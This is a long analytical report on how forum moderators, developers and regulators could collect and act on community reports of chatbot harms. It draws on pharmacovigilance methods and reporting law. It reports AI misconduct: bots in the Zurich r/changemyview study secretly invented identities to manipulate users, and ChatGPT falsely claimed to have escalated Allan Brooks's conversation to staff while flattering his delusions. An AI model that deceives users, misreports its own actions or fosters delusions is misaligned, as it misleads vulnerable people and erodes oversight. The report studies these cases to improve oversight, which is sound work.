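Volunteer moderators face conflict within their teams as well as long hours. *Why do volunteer content moderators quit?* reports a survey of people who had stopped moderating Facebook groups and subreddits. Their distress came from fights with other moderators, harmful behaviour by team leaders and a lack of time. The two main reasons they gave for quitting were too little time and struggles with fellow moderators, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024).

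An official role would probably add to moderators' workload and disagreements, since they would have to find time to write reports for developers and agree on what to put in them. One moderator might think a post shows a dangerous delusion, while another thinks it is a short story. At present they can remove the post for breaking a rule without deciding which it is, but they would have to take a position to report it to a developer.

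Burnout is already fairly common among moderators. One in five reported it in a survey by IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators on independent social networks. IFTAS's *The Moderator Experience* also reports that many had no formal guidance and nobody to share the work with.

Disturbing posts seem to drive away volunteers less often than paid moderators, according to *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026). That could change if volunteers became responsible for reading accounts of psychosis and suicide closely enough to report them. A passage from the quitting study, quoted in *Volunteer content moderators are likely to experience burnout, new study suggests* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023), already compares moderators' distress with that of people who answer crisis lines. Paid moderators have been able to sue, and Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million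 to former moderators who said the work had harmed them psychologically, according to Coda Story. Volunteers have no employer to sue, and some of them are children. Reddit, Discord, Twitch and Facebook all let people moderate from the age of 13, according to *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025).

### Three masters and a fourth

Matias (2016) argues in *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* that moderators serve the platform, the members and their fellow moderators. Matias calls this work "civic labor" because moderators don't do it solely for any one of these groups and have to justify it to all three.

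A protest in July 2015 strained all three relationships. Reddit had dismissed an employee who helped moderators run live interviews with well-known people, and the moderators of more than 2,200 subreddits closed their forums. The company, which was losing advertising revenue, gave in within hours. But moderators also pressed one another to show solidarity, and members pressed them to join the protest or stay out of it. Some communities censured or removed moderators who had joined without consulting their members.

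An official reporting role would give volunteer moderators a fourth party to answer to, the developer or regulator who receives the reports. Suppose a member writes that a chatbot persuaded them to stop taking their medication. The member wants advice and privacy, the other moderators want to clear the queue, and the platform may want the post removed. The developer wants the full conversation, the date and a way to contact the member. Moderators can currently ignore the developer, but in an official role they would have to decide whose wishes to put first.

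Moderators would also have much less power over a developer they answered to than they have over Reddit. When moderators closed their forums in 2015, Reddit lost money. A developer would lose little if a subreddit closed, and might welcome the closure if the subreddit had been collecting complaints about its product.

Volunteers worked under a similar arrangement when Women, Action and the Media, a campaigning organisation, had them review reports of harassment on Twitter and take cases to the company. Some critics said they were doing work that Twitter should pay for, and others accused them of censorship. The volunteers handled cases at all hours and became targets of harassment themselves, and one dropped out after severe post-traumatic stress. The organisation also had to manage its relationship with Twitter to keep its access. Needing access gives a group a reason to soften its criticism,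 although Matias doesn't say this one did.

### The r/changemyview experiment

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. If someone succeeds, the member awards them a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments in these debates to test how persuasive they were.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best through a series of contests, and the winner was posted after a random delay. Some replies were generic, while others were tailored to the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. A third set came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had previously won deltas. The researchers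 said they checked every comment for harm before it was posted.

The bots invented identities. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the bots claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity in 43% of the 1,532 comments in a later archive. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the full number of comments as 1,783.

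Ho's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* reports a later statement by the researchers that 21 of their 34 original accounts were shadowbanned within two weeks. The other 13 carried on. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, Reddit said it had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became known. But the moderators learned of the experiment only on 17 March, when the researchers wrote to them after it had ended. If Reddit had told the moderators about the accounts it was hiding, they could have looked for the rest.

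The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators' announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the researchers switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without first consulting the committee.

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication, apologise publicly, review how it had approved the study and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The university said it had formally warned the study's leader and would be stricter. But it couldn't legally prevent publication, and it thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

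On 26 April the moderators told the community, which had 3.8 million members, about the experiment. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

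The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that malicious users of AI wouldn't ask for consent either. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why the researchers couldn't have asked the moderators. They probably didn't ask because the moderators would have refused, as the moderators later confirmed. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that he felt violated, though he thought the researchers were "well-meaning".

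#### What communities object to

The moderators of r/changemyview accepted research that observed members but not research that manipulated them. One told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that they were happy to give researchers data, especially those who asked first. Their announcement contrasted the experiment with a study in which OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's debates. Reddit later authorised the moderators to release the archive of bot comments that Jaidka and Ahmed used.

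By this standard, a developer could read what people write about its chatbot, but its staff couldn't pose as distressed users to see how a forum reacts.

Some communities object to silent observation too. Researchers in Britain collected public posts from r/schizophrenia, removed identifying details and published a paper in June 2024 about what it is like to receive the diagnosis. The subreddit required researchers to get its moderators' approval, but these researchers hadn't contacted them. After complaints, the researchers retracted the paper. In Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, one moderator said that speaking even semi-anonymously is "no small feat" for someone with schizophrenia who struggles with paranoia.

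That case better indicates how people might feel about reports on AI-related delusions. Someone who suspects that a technology company is watching them would be right if a moderator were sending that company summaries of their posts. Even if the summaries named no one, the person might stop posting in the one place where others recognise what is happening to them.

#### Who can consent for a community

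Asking the moderators is better than asking nobody, but moderators can't simply speak for their members. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) notes that moderators are typically not elected and that most communities have few procedural checks on their power. Members who dislike a decision can leave, but leaving does little for someone whose story has already gone to a developer.

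Moderators could put the question to a vote. After learning about the paper, the moderators of r/schizophrenia polled their users, who chose to keep the rule requiring approval for research. The moderators also introduced a tag that people could display beside their usernames to opt out of research, but removed it because nobody used it. Perhaps few people minded being studied once the moderators were checking each request, or perhaps people who want privacy don't want to say so next to their usernames.

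A forum's members could vote on whether to send out monthly counts, since a count reveals little about anybody. But sharing one member's chatbot conversations would require that member's own permission, whatever the others voted for. If the member is in crisis, whoever asks would have to wait until the member is well enough to decide.

### What could go wrong in a formal role

One risk is that volunteers would be blamed for cases nobody reported. Today, few people would expect a volunteer to have warned OpenAI about a member who later came to harm. If a law made the forum an official monitor, the member's family could reasonably ask why the volunteers had said nothing. Whether a court would hold a volunteer responsible would depend on the country and the wording of the law. But fear of blame alone could lead a moderator to report everything, making the useful warnings hard to find, or to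 stop keeping a tally so that nobody could prove what the moderator had known.

An official role also makes a volunteer easier to find and harass. In November 2025 the moderator of a subreddit about volunteering quit after two angry people phoned them at home. On their own website, Coyote Communications (2025), the moderator attributes the calls to having been open on Reddit about who they were. The moderator was also tired of strangers demanding proof of their expertise. A developer would probably want a named contact, and members who love a chatbot may be furious with whoever they think got it changed. The users who campaigned to bring back GPT-4o were angry with OpenAI, but in a similar case they might blame a moderator who had reported the chatbot's flattery.

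Money and privileges create a different problem, because companies can use them to influence moderators. Matias describes a 2015 case in which a games company offered moderators early access to a Star Wars game if they would remove material that the company didn't want published. One moderator told Reddit's staff, and the others temporarily removed that person from the team. Reddit then banned the others for accepting a bribe. In another case, a phone manufacturer offered perks to the moderators of a subreddit that often discussed its products, and asked them to make its employees moderators. The moderators reported the offer to Reddit and posted the messages for members to see.

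An AI developer could offer similar benefits, such as free subscriptions, early access to new models or invitations to meet its engineers. It wouldn't need to ask for silence in return, because a moderator who enjoys trying each model a week early would risk losing that access by publicly accusing the company of harming people. The games company case suggests that moderators with benefits to lose may also pressure colleagues who speak up.

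### Pay and other remedies

If reporting added a tenth to the 466 hours of volunteer work logged each day across Reddit, paying volunteers $20 an hour for the extra work would cost about $340,000 a year. The true cost would be higher because the logs miss so much work, but a large AI company could still easily afford it.

The harder problem is that payment can change the relationship between volunteers and the company. In the 1990s the internet company AOL gave discounts and other perks to the volunteers who ran its chatrooms, who eventually numbered about 14,000. As the company grew, it controlled their work more closely, and some came to see themselves as mistreated employees. They sued in 1999 and eventually won a $15 million settlement. The Reddit moderators whom Matias interviewed insisted that they didn't want pay, and one who brought up AOL said the difference was that Reddit left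 them alone. Reddit also banned third-party payments to moderators in 2012, after a publisher's marketing firm hired a moderator who then posted links to the publisher's site. A developer that paid moderators directly would probably break that rule. A fund that several developers paid into but none controlled would reduce the conflict of interest, although Reddit would still have to allow it.

*Paid liaison staff* can take over some of the work without putting volunteers on a payroll. In 2015, Reddit dismissed an employee who had done this well, and moderators shut down much of the site in protest. The dismissal left moderators without support in the middle of a live interview, so a liaison service needs more than one person. Reimagining the Internet's *Reddit is powered by community moderators* interviews Christine Moellenberndt, who worked with moderators at Reddit for seven years and doubts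 that relying on volunteers is sustainable. An AI developer's liaison staff could also write the reports and ask a moderator only to check them, but they would still work for the company that the reports were about.

*Opt-in reporting* would protect communities that want no part in oversight, but it would leave large gaps. Li, Hecht and Chancellor invited 400 randomly chosen subreddits to share their moderation logs, and 36 (9%) accepted, which gives a rough idea of how many might agree to report. Several moderators wrote to check that only the research team would see the data. A full log reveals more about moderators than a monthly count would, so more communities might agree to share a count, but they might also trust a developer less than a university. Either way, the communities that volunteered would be unrepresentative.

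Aggregate counts avoid many of the privacy problems because moderators don't have to hand over names or posts. Matias found several large subreddits that already published totals of their moderation decisions. One, with 10 million subscribers, produced a five-page report to answer common complaints and improve relations with its members. A similar report could include a count of posts about chatbots, which members would see at the same time as the developer. That would preserve members' trust better than a private message to the developer. In a small forum, though, regulars might guess who was behind a count of one.

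*A duty to answer* would spare volunteers the frustration of writing reports that nobody answers. But an answer may not be enough, as the r/changemyview case shows. The university investigated the complaint, replied and explained its reasoning, much as a developer with such a duty might, but it turned down the moderators' main request. The researchers gave up publication only after the moderators had told the public. The university said the researchers did so voluntarily, but the timing suggests that publicity mattered. If the moderators had agreed to confidentiality in exchange for an official channel, they would have had only the university's answer. Any duty for developers to answer should therefore leave volunteers free to publish both the report and the reply, after removing anything that could identify the person harmed.

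## How developers could collect and test community reports

Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, got several answers when he reported his own case to OpenAI, but none of them dealt with what he had written. In May 2025 he had come to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. When he realised that the chatbot had been feeding his delusions, he told it that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks doubted this, it assured him that his distress had set off an automatic alarm and that it had raised another one manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it said staff would review the conversation "as a high-severity incident".

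ChatGPT had made all of this up. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reconstructs the exchange from the full transcript of more than a million words. ChatGPT was so insistent that Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wondered whether the company had added such a feature since he left. OpenAI confirmed to him that ChatGPT can't send a conversation for human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged it.

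Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcript. After some messages from an automated screener, support told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He asked support to send the case to the company's safety or legal staff. Support replied that chatbots sometimes make things up, and encouraged him to press thumbs-down on bad answers. OpenAI had already admitted that such ratings had helped make ChatGPT sycophantic. Brooks wrote again with files of excerpts, and still saw no sign that anybody with the power to change ChatGPT had read them.

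Adler accepts that OpenAI gets an enormous number of messages and that many support staff aren't equipped to help people in crisis. But they only needed to recognise that Brooks's email wasn't about settings and forward it to someone who could act on it.

### What OpenAI's classifiers could have flagged

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI and MIT had released a set of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to measure how a chatbot treats its user emotionally. Adler ran some of them on Brooks's conversation. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, a reposted TechCrunch article, reports that in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. Futurism gives the same percentages without mentioning the sample, so they look like figures for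 the whole conversation.

Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, studied a million-word ChatGPT conversation that showed how quickly such delusions can take hold. He told Fortune that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025). Adler applied the classifiers months later, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI was running them on users' conversations at the time, so there may not have been a signal at all.

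The percentages also lack a comparison with ordinary conversations. A chatbot helping somebody plan a holiday may agree with nearly everything they say, and a classifier that flags most conversations like this would be useless for detecting harm. OpenAI could have checked this by running the same classifiers on a random sample of ordinary conversations.

Even so, OpenAI had the conversation, tools for describing what was wrong with it, and a detailed complaint from the person harmed. It's hard to think of anything else a community could have supplied. Information like this provides oversight only if it reaches someone who has the authority to act on it and must decide whether to.

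#### What has changed since

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, including by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks during long sessions. OpenAI also added psychosis and mania to its standard safety tests in October 2025. These changes should make cases like Brooks's rarer, but they affect what ChatGPT tells users, and the spokesperson's statement didn't mention how support staff handle complaints.

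Some of OpenAI's automatic flags reach people. *Our commitment to community safety* describes systems that look for possible policy violations or harmful activity, such as threats and weapons development, after which the company assesses the flagged account or conversation. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that OpenAI may notify a teenager's parents if its systems and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm by the teenager.

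Neither arrangement clearly fits a case where ChatGPT has convinced an adult that he is saving the world. He hasn't threatened anyone or broken a usage policy, and the fault is in the chatbot's messages.

Adler recommends regularly testing whether chatbots describe their own abilities accurately. This improvement would take little effort, because a chatbot that can't file a report can at least tell the user so and link to a form. Other users besides Brooks need this too. Adler writes that another distressed user, who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

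### The channels developers run now

Most developers let users rate answers and contact support, and some run forums where staff occasionally reply. Developers also run more formal channels, mainly for security researchers. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells outsiders how to report a flaw, and a bug bounty pays them for reporting one.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, four of which belong to large developers. The table shows these four as they were between July 2025 and January 2026.

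| Form | What it covers | Required fields | Anonymous reports? | Route to publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Report Content | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No | No |
| OpenAI, Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Google, bug bounty for AI | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No | Yes |

OpenAI's content form is the only one of the four meant for general users. It is also the only one with neither anonymous reporting nor a route to publication, so a moderator would have to give their identity and could not count on anyone outside OpenAI seeing the report. Anthropic also runs a bounty for flaws in its models' safety, but Longpre and colleagues describe it as invite-only.

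Many smaller companies do less than large ones to collect reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Thirty-six percent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The policies that did address AI usually accepted reports about stolen models or leaked data, but only 45% covered harmful output and 17% covered hallucination. Piao and colleagues also looked at 320 public incidents involving these companies, and most concerned the content that AI systems produced. Formal channels therefore tend to exclude the kind of harm the public hears about most often.

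Companies have some reason to exclude reports of problems like excessive flattery from their bounties. A company can test whether a stolen password works, but people can disagree about whether an answer is too flattering, and a bounty for flattering answers would attract thousands of screenshots. Companies that exclude these reports still need to send them somewhere better than a general support inbox.

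### A shared form for reporting flaws

In 2025, Longpre and several co-authors proposed a common way to report flaws in general-purpose AI. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) says the proposal includes a thorough legal overview and a sample workflow for reports. FLARE-AI, published in June 2026, implements the idea as working software with an online demonstration.

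A person using FLARE-AI first says whether the flaw has already harmed someone, whether a malicious person could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs them to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

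The result is a file that both people and software can read. The reporter can download it without giving a name, or send it to several developers, databases and security bodies at once. This matters when a flaw affects more than one product, because someone who finds that three companies' chatbots all encourage the same delusion currently has to fill in three different forms. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends going further, with coordination centres where a company could subscribe to every report tagged with its model's name.

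Early take-up of FLARE-AI is promising but limited. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Several organisations committed to receiving reports through FLARE-AI, and security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found. Nobody has yet shown that it increases the number of useful reports or gets flaws fixed sooner, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future work.

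The main limitation of flaw reporting for communities is that each report describes one flaw. Forty people who each think a chatbot has become a little more flattering have forty weak observations rather than a flaw they can submit. Dai and colleagues argue that flaw reporting needs a further stage, in which someone decides in advance what result would lead to action, then combines reports about the same system over time. They knew of no public system in mainstream use that does this for AI.

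### From a post to a decision

A developer could collect and test community reports with the staff and data it already has. The steps below follow an invented case based on what happened to Brooks. After an update, people on several forums write that a chatbot claims to have reported their conversations to the company.

1. **Gather.** Staff collect posts from forums they have chosen in advance, along with support emails and comments left in the product, in one place. For each report they record the date, the model and version, the country, and whether the person used the website, an app or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details to fix a flaw, but most forms ask only for the model's name.

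2. **Remove duplicates.** One person may post on three forums and also email support. Staff count that person once, and treat a news article about the post as a copy. They also mark reports written before the complaint became well known, since these are more likely to be independent.

3. **Separate the symptom from the supposed cause.** "It told me it had sent my chat to the safety team" is a symptom. "They are spying on us" is a theory about the cause. Staff record them in different columns so they don't dismiss an accurate observation because of a wild explanation, as they easily could have done with the complaints about Claude.

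4. **Compare with a baseline.** Some people probably reported this symptom before the update too. Staff therefore check whether it makes up a larger share of posts about the new version than of posts about older ones.

5. **Reproduce.** Testers send the same messages to the old and new versions, several hundred times each, because a chatbot's answers vary. If the false claim appears in 30 of 400 attempts with the new version and 2 of 400 with the old, the update has probably made it more common. If the problem arises only late in long conversations, they need to replay a whole conversation, which requires a user willing to supply one.

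6. **Check the logs.** Staff search a sample of all conversations for the symptom. Unlike the posts, this sample has a denominator, so it can show how many people are affected and whether the rate rose on the day of the update. It will also include people who believed the claim and so had no reason to complain.

7. **Act.** A named person decides what to do by a fixed date. That person should be able to delay or undo an update without first persuading the team that released it. If the symptom is dangerous, they can act before anyone knows the cause.

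8. **Answer publicly.** The company replies where the complaint began, explaining what it checked, what it found and what it will do. It should also reply when it finds nothing. Otherwise users never learn that they were wrong, and they can't point out that it checked the wrong version.

Users can help with the fifth step if they have suitable tools. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built WeAudit, a system that shows a model's answers to two requests side by side and lets users report a problem and others verify it. In an early study, a participant who suspected bias in pictures of "An African man and his car" added "in the U.S." to the request, and then "in Africa". Forty-five people later used WeAudit for three weeks to examine an image generator, and the industry practitioners who saw their reports found them useful. But comparing two pictures is much quicker than comparing two month-long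 conversations, so the approach would suit sudden changes in a chatbot better than slow ones.

Some reports should skip most of these steps. Brooks was one person reporting a serious harm, and he had the evidence, so a procedure that waited for thirty similar posts would have failed him too. If a report mentions psychosis, suicide or violence, a trained staff member should read it the day it arrives, and the company can add it to the count afterwards.

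### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators have long had to decide which side effects to investigate without knowing how many people had them. One of their methods, the proportional reporting ratio, would suit the fourth step. It compares a side effect's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about all other drugs. A developer could make the same comparison with a new version of its chatbot in place of the drug and a symptom in place of the side effect.

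Suppose that staff have collected 9,000 posts, 1,000 about the new version and 8,000 about the others.

| Invented example | Posts with the symptom | Other posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 (*a*) | 970 (*b*) | 1,000 |
| Other versions | 40 (*c*) | 7,960 (*d*) | 8,000 |

The formula is:

[*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)] = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (40 ÷ 8,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

The symptom's share of posts is therefore six times as large for the new version as for older versions. Raw counts would have misled the staff, since more people reported the symptom in older versions. Using shares also helps if enthusiasts try a new version first and complain about everything, because their other complaints increase the total number of posts about that version.

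Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give a common rule that a result deserves attention if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from those expected if the symptom were equally common in both groups of posts. Here chi-square is about 69, so chance alone is a very unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3.8 to 9.6.

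The ratio is useful for choosing which complaints to investigate first, but a ratio of 6 doesn't mean that users of the new version are six times as likely to have the problem. The calculation uses posts, and nobody knows how many users each post represents. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that researchers often make this mistake with drugs, and they advise against using such ratios to rank the safety of different products. A developer also shouldn't use them to claim that its chatbot is safer than a competitor's.

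#### What publicity does to the ratio

The chi-square calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to post. A popular thread or a newspaper article breaks that assumption and can move the ratio in either direction.

| What happens next | New version | Other versions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 of 1,000 | 40 of 8,000 | 6 |
| An article prompts 50 more people to report the symptom in the new version | 80 of 1,050 | 40 of 8,000 | 15.2 |
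| It prompts 160 more people to report the symptom in other versions | 30 of 1,000 | 200 of 8,160 | 1.2 |
| The new version attracts 2,000 complaints about its price | 30 of 3,000 | 40 of 8,000 | 2 |

The chatbot behaves identically in all four rows. In the second, an article makes the fault look much worse than before. In the third, people using older versions recognise the symptom and report it too, so the difference between versions almost disappears. Similarly, after a company withdrew one statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, reports of the same muscle damage increased for other statins. In the last row, an unrelated controversy makes a possible fault look smaller, bringing it down to the threshold for attention.

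Cutroneo and colleagues suggest tracking the ratio over time. If it had already reached 6 before the first article appeared, the article can't explain it. Staff should be more sceptical if it rose from 1 the day before the article to 15 the day after, although readers may have learned from the article how to recognise a real fault. Cutroneo and colleagues also note that recent studies have found publicity affects drug signals less than researchers once thought. It may have more effect on a forum, where everyone can read earlier complaints before writing their own.

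### The largest test so far, with drugs

*Recommendations for the Use of Social Media in Pharmacovigilance* (van Stekelenborg, Ellenius and colleagues, 2019) describes the European Union's WEB-RADR project, which spent three years studying whether social media could reveal side effects of drugs. The project's main statistical test is the closest thing to a large trial of how a developer would use forum posts to detect harm from AI systems.

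*Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) draws on more than six million Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs from March 2012 to March 2015. Software picked out mentions of possible side effects. The researchers then applied several methods, including the proportional reporting ratio and simple counts, and checked the results against two lists of known problems. One list contained 200 safety signals that experts had validated, and the other contained 62 changes to American drug labels. The researchers did the same with VigiBase, an international database of individual reports of suspected side effects.

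The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve, which is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen real side effect a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 200 validated signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Accuracy, 62 label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
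| Validated signals found early, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes found early, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

Scanning social media did no better than chance at telling real side effects from false ones. The 31 signals it found early are therefore less impressive than they look, because even a method that performs at chance will flag some real side effects. VigiBase did better but was not excellent, and it did not detect most of the problems until after experts had recognised them. Caster and colleagues concluded that scanning Twitter and Facebook should not replace other kinds of drug monitoring.

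Their software mostly matched strings of text, a very basic method even then, according to a later review, *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*. It could easily have missed someone who wrote that their legs "felt like concrete". The review argues that this severely weakens the negative conclusion, and that social media might still help with neglected subjects such as drugs taken during pregnancy.

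Another review, *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. Most of the 14 studies it covers found signals on social media between three months and nine years before regulators acted. But these studies looked at drugs that regulators did eventually act on, so they are better evidence of what can be detected on social media than of how many false alarms it produces. Regulators also tend to act long after they first suspect a problem. More usefully, the review found that most of the successful studies used specialised health forums, which have more reports from patients and fewer irrelevant posts.

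Posts on health forums may describe milder problems than official reports do. Duh, Cremieux and colleagues compared posts on AskaPatient.com with reports to the US drug regulator (*Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, 2016). For muscle pain with the statin atorvastatin, 2.5% of the posts described a serious case, compared with 38.2% of the official reports. People who posted were also about ten years younger on average than those in the official reports.

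### Why chatbots may be different

Developers have some advantages over the WEB-RADR researchers. They can use language models to recognise complaints that don't use the expected words. Many complaints about chatbots also appear on forums devoted to a single product, which are more like the specialised health forums than Twitter. Dai and colleagues mention research on r/ChatGPT which found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy or companionship increased substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. OpenAI could have spotted this increase almost as it happened, but couldn't have determined from the posts how common such use was.

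AI developers' biggest advantage over drug companies is in checking a possible signal once someone has found it. A developer can send the same message to last month's model and search millions of conversations. A drug company can't repeat a patient's dose under identical conditions to see whether the same rash appears, and it has no record of what happens inside the patient's body. Because checking a false alarm may take days instead of years, a developer can tolerate many more of them.

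Other differences from drug monitoring make the developer's job harder. Unlike a pill, which stays the same for decades, a chatbot may change several times in a month, so posts about any one version have little time to accumulate. Users often don't know which version they have. If everyone receives the new version at once, staff can only compare it with the old one by using last month's posts, written when people were complaining about other things. Drug researchers also share a standard dictionary of side effects, while AI researchers have several competing lists of harms.

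Some faults are also far easier to find than others because posts about them go viral. Dai and colleagues observe that GPT-4o's flattery made for funny and alarming screenshots. Slightly worse medical advice for speakers of one language wouldn't produce such screenshots, so staff can't rely on a report's popularity to decide what to investigate.

Nobody can yet run the equivalent of WEB-RADR for chatbots, because there is no list of 200 confirmed faults with reliable dates. Developers could start one by keeping the internal records described earlier as necessary for a fair test of users' complaints. Until they do, the drug results support using forums to investigate particular complaints, but they give little support for replacing any existing monitoring with software that scans everything.

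### Matching posts to accounts

When a post describes serious harm, the developer's staff may want to read the conversation behind it. They could often find it without asking the poster, because a few sentences copied from a chatbot's answer into a Reddit post probably appear word for word in only one conversation in the developer's logs. But searching for those sentences would connect a pseudonymous Reddit account with a chatbot account, and perhaps with a name and payment details.

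People who post under a pseudonym don't expect a company to link their posts to their private conversations. Someone who wrote about a psychotic episode on a support forum could find that the company now holds that post, their private conversations, and everything else they have written under the same username. They might also be planning to sue the company. If users learned that staff used quotes to find their conversations, they would have good reason to stop quoting the chatbot, and quotations are the most useful part of a report.

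Staff can investigate most reports without learning who wrote the original post. For example, to find out whether a chatbot falsely claims to report conversations, they can search a large sample of chats for that kind of claim and look only at the counts by date and version.

If a developer needs a particular conversation, it can reply to the post and ask for it. The user could then send a link to the relevant part through the product, after seeing exactly what the link will share. The developer should promise to use the conversation only for the investigation, limit who can read it, and delete it by a stated date. It shouldn't ask a moderator for the user's identity.

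Asking for permission leaves out people who are still deluded and see nothing to report. Their relatives may be desperate for someone to investigate, but knowing another adult's username doesn't entitle a relative to consent for them. A developer can still examine what the relative describes, try to reproduce it, and run its classifiers on conversations in general. The case for identifying someone without permission is much stronger if a post suggests that they are about to kill themselves or attack somebody. Even then, only staff trained for emergencies should identify the person, and they should tell the people who can help only what they need to know.

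Cutroneo and colleagues note that the US drug regulator publishes the coded parts of its side-effect reports, such as the drug and the reaction, but not the patients' stories, which contain sensitive information. Researchers who need the stories have to request them. An AI developer could likewise publish monthly counts of symptoms for each version and keep the conversations private. Outsiders could then calculate the ratios and ask why the developer had not responded to a sixfold rise in a symptom.

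## How regulators and public databases could use community reports

A developer can publish monthly counts of complaints and still ignore questions about them. A public authority can demand answers from the developer, and a public database can keep a record of the harm after the company has lost interest. But legislators designed most of the official channels available in late 2026 for disasters, illegal posts or companies reporting on themselves, and the harms that forum members report seldom fit these categories.

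### What the law provides

Suppose a moderator's anonymous tally shows that 40 members in one month seemed to have delusions involving the same chatbot. The moderator might consider these channels:

| Channel | Who reports | What counts | Who must respond | Does the tally qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | Nobody, if the report comes from the public | Almost certainly not |
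| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The authority that receives the report | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The developer must investigate and report | Only as a lead for the developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | Suspected breaches of the Act | The authority must take it into account | Only as evidence of a breach |
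| EU trusted flaggers | Approved organisations | Illegal content on online platforms | The platform, with priority | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Nobody | Yes, as one complaint among many |

#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

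- someone steals or tampers with the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that determine how a very large AI model behaves), and a person dies or is hurt
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm
- a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is hurt
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

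Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. If a chatbot's flattery put 100 people in hospital over a summer, that probably wouldn't count, because the harm would come from 100 separate sets of conversations and the chatbot would have done none of these things. A single death could count as a loss of control, but the law doesn't define that term, and it doesn't fit well with a chatbot that agrees with its users because its training rewarded agreement.

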